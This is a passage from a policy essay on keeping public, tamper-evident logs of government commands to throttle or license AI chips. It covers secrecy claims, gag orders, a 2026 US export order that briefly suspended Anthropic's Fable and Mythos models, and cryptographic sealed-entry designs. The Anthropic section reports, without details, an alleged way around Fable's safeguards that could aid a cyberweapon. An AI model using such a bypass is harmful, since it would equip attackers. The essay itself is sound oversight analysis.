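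Fear of exposure can't be credited with the whole decline. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* links the fall in 2024 largely to a law passed that year, which added compliance measures and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. ODNI is the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The count had already halved in 2023, before that law. There was also no comparison group, and the totals don't separate improper searches from proper ones, so some of the searches that stopped may have been legitimate.

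The FBI also had a reason to follow the rules that a group seizing power would lack. The 2024 law renewed the Section 702 powers for only two years, so Congress could let them expire if the FBI's record was bad. A legislature could put the same pressure on a chip agency by making its licensing power expire every two years. This might restrain an agency that wants to keep its power, but it would not restrain a group that expects to control the legislature.

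The effect may not last, either. The count rose by about a third in 2025, though this was small compared with the earlier fall. ExecutiveGov, a news site, called the rise "slight" and credited stronger controls with keeping the number below earlier levels. The public also learns of such changes late. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) published the 2025 count in April 2026, when a chip seizure that began in January 2025 would have been over for more than a year.

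### Moving to methods that nobody records

People who learn that somebody is watching one kind of cheating may switch to another. Olken found signs of this. The auditors checked receipts and inspected the roads but did not look at whom the villages had hired. In the villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Only about 30% of the households surveyed had such work, so these are large differences. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken leans toward nepotism as the explanation but does not call the evidence conclusive, since the officials may have hired people they trusted to work well.

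The Afghan experiment suggests the opposite, at least locally. The best-connected candidate got about seven fewer votes at a polling center within a kilometer of one that had received a letter, so the fraud did not just move to nearby centers. Managers may have told one another about the photographs. Callen and Long call their test speculative, and they could not work in rural areas, where candidates might have made up the lost votes. They cite a study of voter registration in Ghana in which observers pushed some irregularities into places without observers.

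The other two studies cannot settle the question. The hospital counted only the access that its software flagged, so it would have missed an employee who asked a colleague to look up a record. The FBI's totals do not show whether agents found the same information another way. ExecutiveGov reports that the number of search terms for Americans at three other agencies stayed roughly stable in 2025. This is weak evidence against a shift to those agencies that year, but the FBI's large decline came earlier.

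A group seizing computing power would have several unlogged methods, such as ordering a cloud provider to close accounts or cutting a data center's electricity. The formula shows when the group would switch to them. Suppose G and F are both 1, and remote hardware actions would succeed 60% of the time, while the unlogged methods would succeed 35% of the time because they are slower and involve more people. Without a log, c is 0.2 for both kinds of method.

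| Method | Expected gain without a log | Expected gain if the log makes punishment certain |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hardware actions | 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Unlogged methods | 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.22 | 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.22 |

The log would cut the expected gain from remote actions by more than half, but the group would switch to the unlogged methods and still expect a net gain. To deter the group, other safeguards would have to raise the chance of punishment for the unlogged methods above 54%, since 0.35 / 0.65 is about 0.54. The legal duty to report account closures and power cuts, suggested earlier, could raise that chance only if people obeyed it.

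Even so, the switch would make the seizure harder. In this example, the chance of success falls from 60% to 35% because the group would need cloud engineers, utility staff and perhaps the police to cooperate. Unlike a license server, any of these people could refuse or call a journalist.

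## Secrecy claims that would defeat the log

A group that could not keep its orders out of the log might have the entries classified instead. Most governments can already withhold information on national security grounds, sometimes for good reasons. The law that creates the log therefore has to specify which parts of an entry officials may hide, for how long, and with whose consent.

### Five things officials might hide

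When the agency halves the speed of operator C's chips, it might want to hide the action, the target, the reason, the legal basis, or the fact that anyone can slow these chips remotely. Officials often claim secrecy for several of these at once, but hiding each one damages the log in a different way.

| Hidden | What readers can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| That the action occurred | Nothing, unless an owner complains | The whole purpose of the log |
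| Target | Count the actions and see their size and dates | Direct evidence of favoritism |
| Reason | See who lost capacity and compare how the agency treats owners | The chance to show that the reason is false |
| Legal basis | See who acted and against whom | The means to argue that the order was unlawful |
| The capability itself | Nothing, because publishing a log would reveal it | The log |

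With only five operators, hiding the targets does less harm than it appears to. Suppose the log shows that the agency stopped two large operators and halved the speed of two others, without naming them. Operator C knows it is one of the four, so it can still count on the two stopped rivals to resist. Outsiders would have to find out which operator was still running at full speed, which a journalist could probably do.

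For a few weeks, hiding the reason for a command does little harm if an independent reviewer can see it. Hiding the legal basis is the hardest to justify, because the statute is already public. A government could reply that a section number hints at the target, since a provision about foreign armies suggests that the target is a foreign army. But without the section number, the victim's lawyers have to guess which law to argue about.

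### Good reasons for secrecy

Suppose the agency learns that a smuggler has 3,000 chips in a warehouse and plans to refuse their next licenses on Friday. If the log entry appears on the Monday before, the smuggler can save up licenses or move the chips before inspectors arrive. This is a strong reason to delay the entry, but only until Friday, when the chips stop and the smuggler finds out anyway.

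Some actions work only if the target never finds out. The Stuxnet virus, which security researchers identified in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while showing their operators normal readings. A state might similarly want to make the chips in a foreign weapons laboratory slightly unreliable. No time limit on secrecy would satisfy it, because the sabotage would end once the laboratory read the log. But a group planning a covert seizure would use the same technique against operator C, and a chip cannot distinguish the two purposes. The safer choice for legislators is to ban the use of the licensing system for sabotage, even though this means giving up a weapon. Otherwise, foreign buyers would have good reason to believe Nvidia's warnings about kill switches.

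A published reason can also expose an intelligence source. If the entry accuses operator C of hiding a training run that only six people knew about, C can narrow its search for the informant to those six. A vague reason code would help, but the date alone might identify the informant, and the agency cannot hide the date because C can see when its own chips slow down.

Detailed entries would also show an enemy which sites the issuer can switch off. The enemy could then decide which signing key to steal or which data centers to build with older chips that need no license. Publishing percentages for each owner instead of a list of sites would remove most of this danger. Armed forces might still want their own data centers left out, in which case the log should give the total number of exempt chips.

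Another argument for secrecy is that log entries could cause panic. An entry saying the agency had stopped an operator because its model could help make biological weapons might frighten the public and attract thieves to the model before anyone had secured it. Delaying such an entry by a few days could be sensible. But silence also causes alarm. When Starlink failed in 2022, Ukrainian officials panicked partly because nobody would tell them why.

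### The letter of June 12, 2026

A recent American case about access to AI models, not hardware, shows how much of a secret order can become public, and how quickly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic had built Fable on Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and added safeguards to keep users from accessing them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, it had less than 90 minutes to comply.

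Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a license to export something. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. So private orders are already routine in chip policy, though so far they have governed sales.

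Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, although they review ordinary license applications. He confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through that review, according to S&P Global (2026).

The public learned about the order in pieces. Anthropic first revealed that the order existed and whom it covered. On June 13, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to the outlet that Commerce sent it. On June 15, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described its contents from a copy. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

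Until then, lawyers had to guess at the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, correctly inferred that Commerce was relying on its export regulations but could not tell how far the order reached. Just Security also identified the right statute but discussed the department's power to send private letters about weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had cited a provision about military intelligence.

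The reason for the order is still in dispute. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

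Lutnick mentioned none of this in the letter, according to Gizmodo. The only reason he gave was the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A log entry copied from the letter would have matched the official record but left readers unaware of the bypass that prompted the order. Some observers suspected a third motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

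On June 18, four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote to Lutnick. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked for the department's legal authority, its technical evidence and its criteria for lifting the order, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. The criteria mattered because the order had no end date. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was to last until the department sent a letter revising or rescinding it.

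Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its main provision, which let named organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also draws on a copy of the letter. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced it on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security problems, according to DW, which cited another letter seen by Reuters. A log entry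 for a withdrawal should list its conditions so that readers know what the company agreed to in return.

The order was withdrawn after eighteen days, and the public knew about it almost from the start because Anthropic was free to speak. If Lutnick had been able to forbid the company to disclose the order, it would have had to give its customers some other explanation for the outage.

The department also needed the company's staff to carry out the order. The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Licensed chips would provide one, because stopping them doesn't require the company's help.

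### What the lawyers argued about

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. The other lets it require a license when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worry, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world.

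There was also doubt about whether anyone had exported anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But somebody who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

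Commerce could have argued that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because foreign companies can ask it millions of questions and train their own models on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. That would have supported an order about particular answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models.

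The four House members raised a procedural objection. The statute requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control, and they asked whether it had done either.

No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department withdrew the order a week later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its case by July 7. The suit ended much as the one over Delhi's internet shutdown did, but Legion could sue because it knew why its service had stopped.

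On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic when the Pentagon blacklisted it, and had denied the company the notice it was due. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, she wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. She had internal files, including emails between a senior Pentagon official and Anthropic's chief executive, and said at a hearing that they had made the government's position worse. A reviewer of chip orders would need the same kind of files.

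### Recipients who may not speak

The FBI can demand customer records from telephone and internet companies with a *national security letter*, which needs no judge's approval. It can also forbid the company from telling anyone, if an official certifies that disclosure might harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and sued as "John Doe". The FBI later dropped its demand for the records but kept the gag. Merrill could not identify himself until 2010 or reveal everything the FBI had asked for until late 2015.

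Congress reformed the gag rules that year. A company can now make the government justify a gag in court, and the FBI has to reconsider each gag when the investigation closes or reaches three years. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 2017. Unlike Section 702, the power has no expiry date, and the FBI still has it in 2026.

Even the number of national security letters a company receives is partly secret, since companies may report only ranges such as 0 to 499. Twitter spent almost ten years in court trying to publish exact figures and lost.

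Gags can also distort the law itself by keeping lawmakers misinformed. While Cloudflare was fighting a letter it had received in 2013, it sent a lawyer, Kenneth Carter, to Washington to raise concerns about the FBI's power to send such letters. Carter later recounted that a congressional aide assured him the FBI could not legally send one to a company like Cloudflare, and that the gag kept him from correcting the aide.

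The usual argument for these gags is that the company is a bystander and that disclosure would warn the suspect. This argument applies poorly to a chip owner, which is the target and already knows that its chips have stopped. The argument would apply to a cloud provider that the agency had asked to slow down one customer.

The secrecy of Britain's order to Apple protected a capability rather than an investigation. In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act. Recipients need a minister's permission to reveal even that a notice exists. The Washington Post reported in February that the notice demanded access to encrypted backups that Apple could not read, including those of users outside Britain. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering that level of encryption to new customers in Britain, without mentioning a notice.

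Apple went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and published the bare details. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The press reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users. The tribunal planned to hear the legal challenges early in 2026 on "assumed facts", so that the Home Office would not have to confirm anything. Assumed facts let judges decide whether such a notice could ever be lawful, but not whether a particular one was proportionate. At the start of 2026, most of what the British public knew about the two notices came from leaks and a foreign official.

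### Plans that nobody may read

Some shutdown powers exist as secret plans. Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) is an American plan from 2006 for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, for example to stop somebody from detonating a bomb by phone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for the plan in 2012, a year after San Francisco's transit agency cut off phone service in its stations to hinder a protest. The department first replied that it could find no such record. After EPIC sued, the department released a version with most of the text blacked out.

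In *EPIC v. DHS*, a judge ordered the department in 2013 to release the plan, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2015. American law lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if disclosure could endanger "any individual". The judge took this to mean people the department could identify with some precision, but the appeals court decided that it covered anyone who might be near a future bomb. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, and the central passages appear to have remained secret since.

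The department had a reasonable argument for secrecy. Officials confirm a shutdown request by asking the caller questions, so someone who had read them might be able to impersonate an official and cut off a city's phones, or restore them at the wrong moment. The argument would not work for chips, because an attacker who had read the whole procedure would still need the private key. EPIC was also asking for the plan itself. A record of when and where officials had used it would not have revealed the questions.

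*Presidential emergency action documents* are even more secret. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have drafted these orders so that a president could sign them immediately in a crisis. No complete document is known to have become public, and no court is known to have examined one. Researchers know about them from old memos, budget requests and papers in presidential libraries, many of which the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, has collected. Early drafts provided for censorship and for detaining people considered dangerous. Papers from the George W. Bush administration indicate that at least one draft concerned the president's wartime power to take over or close communications networks. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in 2020 to make presidents show the documents to Congress, but it did not pass.

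Nothing public suggests that any of the drafts covers AI chips. But a president could have an order ready to suspend the duty to publish, and the chip agency might learn of it only on the day it took effect.

### How a rare exemption takes over

There are four ways secrecy claims could end up hiding most of the log entries that matter, though legislators might expect officials to hide only a handful a year.

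Use of a legal power can grow quickly when its definition widens. The FBI made about 8,500 national security letter requests in 2000. In 2001 Congress loosened the test so that the records only had to be relevant to a security investigation, and by 2004 the FBI was making about 56,000 requests a year. The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for company submissions is also broad. A chip law should list the permitted grounds for secrecy, such as protecting a named source, and exclude "national security" as a ground in itself.

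It should also limit how much computing power hidden orders can affect at any time. If the limit were 1% of the country's 500,000 chips, the agency could still act secretly against the smuggler's 3,000 chips, but it could not hide the seizure in the five-operator example, which affects 400,000. The count should include every chip in a cluster that contains a throttled one, because a few slow chips hold back the rest. Limiting the percentage of entries that can be hidden would work less well. If the log gained a million routine entries a day, a 1% limit would let the agency hide 10,000 entries daily, and it needs to hide only four to conceal the seizure.

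**Renewable gags.** Suppose officials review each gag order twice a year and renew 95% of them. After five years, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, would still be in force. If officials instead had to persuade an outside judge each time and succeeded half the time, about one in a thousand would remain. The law should make a gag order lapse unless a judge extends it, and should set a final date beyond which nobody can extend it. Owners should always be free to talk about their own chips.

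A disclosure deadline measured in years would still be too late for a seizure, because the favored operator could finish its training run by day 35. A seven-day limit would reveal the orders about a fifth of the way through that run.

**Compelled log operators.** A government that could not force the chip owner to keep a command secret might force the log operator to do so. It could order the operator to show an entry only to the chip that must obey it, and give the same order to the witnesses that hold full copies of the log. The notice to Apple, an American company, reportedly covered users outside Britain, so putting a witness's computer abroad is not enough if its owner also does business in the country giving the order. Some witnesses should have no staff, assets or customers there. The law could also bar officials from giving secret orders to log operators and witnesses, and make any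 such order void. A government planning a seizure would ignore this law, but a clerk or lawyer working for a witness could cite it when refusing to comply.

**Overrides outside the system.** An agency could avoid the log by making an informal request instead of issuing an order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another AI developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Officials who can make that threat may never need to issue an order. The duty to log informal requests, suggested earlier for the Kill Switch Act, would help if companies also had to report the requests they had agreed to.

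Officials could also bypass the log through cloud providers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to advanced chips, and possibly for any rental of computing power. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported in late November that only the House had passed the bill. If the bill becomes law and the department keeps using private letters, officials could cut off a company's rented chips without changing any license recorded in the log.

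Emergency licenses could provide a third way around the log. If chips accept three unlogged licenses in a row when the log is down, an agency could declare an outage, issue three, log one ordinary license and start again, keeping three-quarters of its licenses off the record. Chips should refuse the next ordinary license until the log contains the three emergency ones. Designers should also not include a master key that works without the log, however rarely anyone expects to use it. A president can suspend a law by signing a document drafted years before, but a circuit that rejects unlogged commands would keep rejecting them.

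### What the law could let officials hide

The limits below assume that at least two of the three members of the independent review panel must agree before officials hide anything. The periods are rough guesses meant to favor an agency pursuing smugglers over one attacking large operators.

| Officials may hide | For how long | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A planned action | Until it takes effect, and at most 7 days | Counts toward the 1% cap |
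| The target's name | 7 days after it takes effect | Not if the owner holds more than 1% of licensed chips |
| The detailed reason | 90 days | Panel sees it within 24 hours, and the reason code stays public |
| Issuer, legal basis, size and end date | Never | Chips reject a command that lacks any of these |
| Lists of sites and methods of detection | No fixed end | Panel can inspect them at any time |

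If chips obey only commands they can find in a public log, officials who want to hide a planned action would need to record the order in advance without revealing it. Cryptography offers some ways to do this.

The smuggler would learn nothing before Friday, and the informant's identity would stay hidden for at least three months. Three months may be too short for an informant still working inside a foreign company, so the panel might need the power to withhold a name for longer while publishing the rest of the reason.

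If these rules had applied to the letter of June 12, Lutnick would have had to publish its existence, target, legal basis and end date that evening. He could have kept the details of the bypass secret until September to keep them from hackers. The panel would have seen the evidence by Saturday, including whatever Anthropic had heard only verbally. Anthropic announced the letter's existence and target anyway, so the rules would have added only the legal basis and an end date, which the letter lacked.

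## Recording secret actions without publishing them

The agency plans to stop the smuggler's 3,000 chips on Friday. It could log the order on Monday as a *sealed entry*, which proves that the agency recorded the order but hides its content until a later date. The log holds a hash of the order, and somebody outside the agency keeps the order itself.

### From sealing to opening

1. The agency writes the complete order, with every field of an ordinary entry, and generates a random value 32 bytes long.
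2. It attaches the random value to the order, hashes the two together and logs the hash. Beside the hash, it publishes whatever it may not hide, such as the legal basis, and the date when the seal ends.
3. It gives the order and the random value to a custodian, which could be the review panel. The custodian hashes them and rejects the order if the result differs from the hash in the log.
4. On Friday, the custodian publishes the order and the random value.
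5. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with Monday's entry.

Cryptographers call the logged hash a *commitment*. It hides the order until Friday and binds the agency to that order, because the agency cannot find a different one with the same hash.

For this order, the seal proves only what officials decided and when, since the public finds out as soon as the chips stop. Seals are more useful for details that should stay secret after an action takes effect. The agency could hash the target's name and the detailed reason separately, each with its own random value, so that the custodian could open the name after 7 days and the reason after 90, the limits suggested earlier.

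### Why the hash needs a random value

The agency's orders follow a standard form, so without the random value the smuggler could guess the whole text. Suppose there are 200 chip owners, 101 possible speeds from 0 to 100%, 20 reason codes, 30 possible start dates and 30 possible durations:

200 × 101 × 20 × 30 × 30 = 363.6 million possible orders

If the log contained only a hash of the sealed order, a smuggler could hash every possible order and look for a match. A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second would try all 360 million possible orders in 36 seconds. Hashing the order together with 32 random bytes makes this search impractical, because the smuggler would also have to guess those bytes, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

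The agency needs a new random value for every entry. If it reused one, opening the first entry would reveal that value to everyone, and they could then guess the orders that were still secret.

### What an observer still learns

A smuggler can read any part of a log entry that isn't hashed. If an entry lists the size of the action as 3,000 chips, he may recognize his own warehouse. He can infer even from a bare hash that the agency is planning something, and he may notice that sealed entries tend to appear a few days before raids.

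In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) addresses the same problem in police surveillance by proposing that messaging companies log every interception order they accept. Each entry would show the country, a reason code, the dates and a commitment to the identity of one device. To start the interception, the company would send the phone the opened commitment and an inclusion proof, and the app would check both before secretly uploading the user's messages. Because an entry covers only one device, watching thousands of people would require thousands of entries. The company could hide the exact number and timing of interceptions by adding fake entries and publishing on a fixed schedule, but the public count would always be at least as high as the real number.

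This would suit a chip log with the 1% cap on secret actions, which is 5,000 of the country's 500,000 chips. Every Monday, the agency would publish 5,000 sealed entries, each covering one chip, and use blanks for those it did not need, so the smuggler would see the same number every week. Sealing the orders in the five-operator example, which affect 400,000 chips, would take 80 weeks' worth of entries. The custodian would have to open the blanks too, or the agency could pass off an embarrassing entry as a blank.

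Under this schedule, an order written on Tuesday would wait until the following Monday. Publishing about 700 entries a day would cut the wait to a day. Counting chips one by one also misses the damage a few slow chips can do to a cluster, so large operators' chips should reject sealed commands altogether.

### Sealed court orders

The most developed design for sealed records is for American surveillance orders. When police want a suspect's emails, a federal judge can order the email company to hand them over, usually under seal so that the suspect does not find out. The seal is supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge who handled such requests, observed that courts often forget to lift it. To read one of these orders, a member of the public would have to find out that it existed, confirm that its seal had expired and ask the right courthouse for it. Smith suggested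 attaching a public cover sheet to every order, with facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) turns the cover sheet into a public ledger. The judge posts a commitment to each order, along with at least the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to the request they send the company and a proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company checks the judge's signature and the police commitment, then posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that it handed over only what the order covered.

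In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The proofs would stop this kind of abuse, because a forged order would not match any commitment on the ledger and the company would know to refuse it.

Frankle and colleagues trust the courts to follow the procedure, but they do not trust one court with another's secrets. They assume that police and companies may cheat. If only one cheats, the other can report it to a judge. If both cheat together, they can record nothing in the ledger. The only safeguard then is that a judge may notice when the evidence reaches a trial, and evidence of a covert seizure might never reach one.

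In a district with few surveillance orders, a judge's post to the log can alert local criminals that someone there is under surveillance. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting the regional appeals court post for its judges, or using a signature that proves only that some judge in the region signed. A chip agency has no similar group of signers to hide among, which is a reason for it to post blank entries as well as real ones.

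### Proofs about an order nobody can read

The police proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, the kind that Buterin suggested for his weekly signatures, so they reveal nothing about the order beyond the claim being proved. Frankle and colleagues built three of them. One shows that whoever posted a commitment knows its contents and so could open it. Another shows that two commitments have the same contents, such as an email address. The third shows that a commitment matches one of up to 1,000 others without revealing which, so that nobody can link a police request to a particular judge.

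A chip agency could use the third proof to show that its sealed order matches one the review panel approved this month. With a further proof, it could show that the hidden target is not one of the large operators. The chip could require these proofs before carrying out the order, but like inclusion proofs, they could not show that the agency's stated reason was true.

Even in 2018, the proofs needed only modest computing resources. Each proof was 287 bytes. On a 16-core computer, making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, depending on its type and the length of the message. Checking a match took a few milliseconds against one commitment and 338 milliseconds against 1,000. Making proofs also required a proving key, a file of up to several hundred megabytes. Whoever generates that key has to destroy the random numbers used to create it, because they could be used to forge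 proofs. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the key together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. For a chip log, at least one of the institutions should be foreign.

Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* considers the case where the laws are also secret. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an agency's recorded actions are consistent with court decisions that the public has never seen. This gives some assurance if the public trusts whoever made the decisions. But a secret rule might let the agency throttle anyone's chips at will, and the proof of compliance would still be valid. A chip log should therefore keep the rules public and seal only the facts of each case.

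### Totals without the details

Frankle and colleagues' design also lets courts publish totals without pooling their secret data. Suppose one judge has issued 7 secret orders and another has issued 5, and three appeals courts compute the total, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. Each judge splits their count into three random-looking shares that add up to it.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Total |
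|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 41 | 88 | 78 | 207, so 7 |
| Second judge | 60 | 13 | 32 | 105, so 5 |
| Sum of shares | 101, so 1 | 101, so 1 | 110, so 10 | 12 |

The three appeals courts in this example publish only their own sums, which add up to 12. None of them learns how many orders either judge issued unless all three pool their shares. The actual design uses the 12 regional appeals courts. In a test with made-up data, programs playing the courts added up the figures of 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. Questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders took far longer, up to tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. All the programs ran on one computer, so the tests left out the delays of a real network.

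If several states each had a chip agency, they could use this method to publish the total number of chips they had secretly stopped. No state would have to reveal its own figure to the others, though any of them could lie about its own.

### Making the power depend on the record

The court design's weak point is that police and companies can choose not to use the ledger. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes a way to remove that choice for encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read. Police could decrypt a message only after publishing a record of the warrant.

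The system has users, police and a judge. The police ask the judge for a warrant, the judge signs it, and the police activate it by posting some facts about it on a public ledger, along with a proof that it obeys rules everybody agreed on beforehand. Slides by Green and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring every warrant to name individual people and publishing a count of the warrants in use. Even if the police and the judge conspired, they could not read a message without leaving a record on the ledger. The ledger holds no keys that a thief could steal.

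Messages sent after the activation are the easier case. The sender's app fetches the latest ledger post and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police, who can open their copy only if an active warrant covers it. For older messages, the app would have to encrypt the police copy before anyone knew whether there would be a warrant. Green and colleagues do this with *extractable witness encryption*, in which the proof that a warrant is on the ledger serves as the key. They also prove that any system for reading old messages with the same guarantees would have to contain a version of this tool. They doubt that the tool exists in general form, give no running times, and stress that they are not proposing anything for real use.

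A chip log only has to cover future actions, which is the easier case, because nobody can throttle a chip retroactively. A chip that demands an inclusion proof for every command already has the property that Green and colleagues wanted. For a sealed command, the chip must also receive the order and the random value privately, hash them and check that the result is in the log. When an agency withholds a license, it sends no command, so the record of unanswered requests has to cover that case.

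In *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues try to handle old messages without the doubtful tool. They split a decryption key among committee members who stay anonymous until their work is done. The committee decrypts a user's secret only after checking that the police have a valid warrant, and each request leaves a public trace. The company running the service keeps part of the secret, so a corrupt committee could not decrypt it alone. An auditor can review the decisions afterwards. Fetzer and colleagues concede that the auditor is very powerful and that the system's encrypted messages are too large for it to be efficient in practice.

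*Transparent decryption* is a simpler related technique. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes trustees who each hold a share of a decryption key and use it only if the request appears in a public log. A chip log could use such trustees to control early access to sealed orders. A court could still have an order opened early, but a trustee who opened one to warn a friend would leave a trace in the log, provided that enough of the other trustees were honest.

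More recent designs apply similar ideas to anonymous communication. *Seldom* (2024) lets authorities unmask some users of an anonymity network and records each request on a "translucent ledger". After a fixed delay, the public learns what the authorities requested, why, and whether they succeeded, but never the user's identity. *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2026 security conference, deals with tracing encrypted messages. None of these systems deals with chips.

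### When to open the seal

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Officials cannot prolong it | May be too short to protect an informant |
| Delay that a court can extend | Fits unusual cases | Depends on the court sometimes refusing |
| Automatic opening | Needs nobody's consent on the day | Cannot make an exception for someone in danger |
| Aggregate counts | Can appear at once, even for orders that stay secret | Do not show who gained or lost |

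Counts help only if they show how many chips are affected. "Four sealed orders this month" would conceal the seizure in the five-operator example, while "400,000 chips under sealed orders" would be major news.

The agency could make opening automatic by encrypting the order so that it can't be read until a set date. A network called drand publishes a random number every few seconds, which its members sign jointly, and the signature for a given moment can serve as the key to a file encrypted for that moment. Nobody can open the file early unless enough members collude, and no official can postpone its opening. But the file would stay encrypted if the network shut down before that date, and the agency could encrypt gibberish unless a custodian checked the order beforehand.

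Splitting the order among ten custodians is more flexible. If any k of them can reconstruct it, then k dishonest custodians can leak it early, and 11 − k can block its opening by refusing to provide their shares or losing them. With k = 3, a leak takes three custodians and a cover-up takes eight. Making leaks easier than cover-ups seems right for a log meant to expose a government, though a smuggler would need to bribe only three people to see an order early. Custodians would be allowed to withhold an order past its date only if the log contained a judge's extension, and never beyond a final date.

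### The rule for hacked companies

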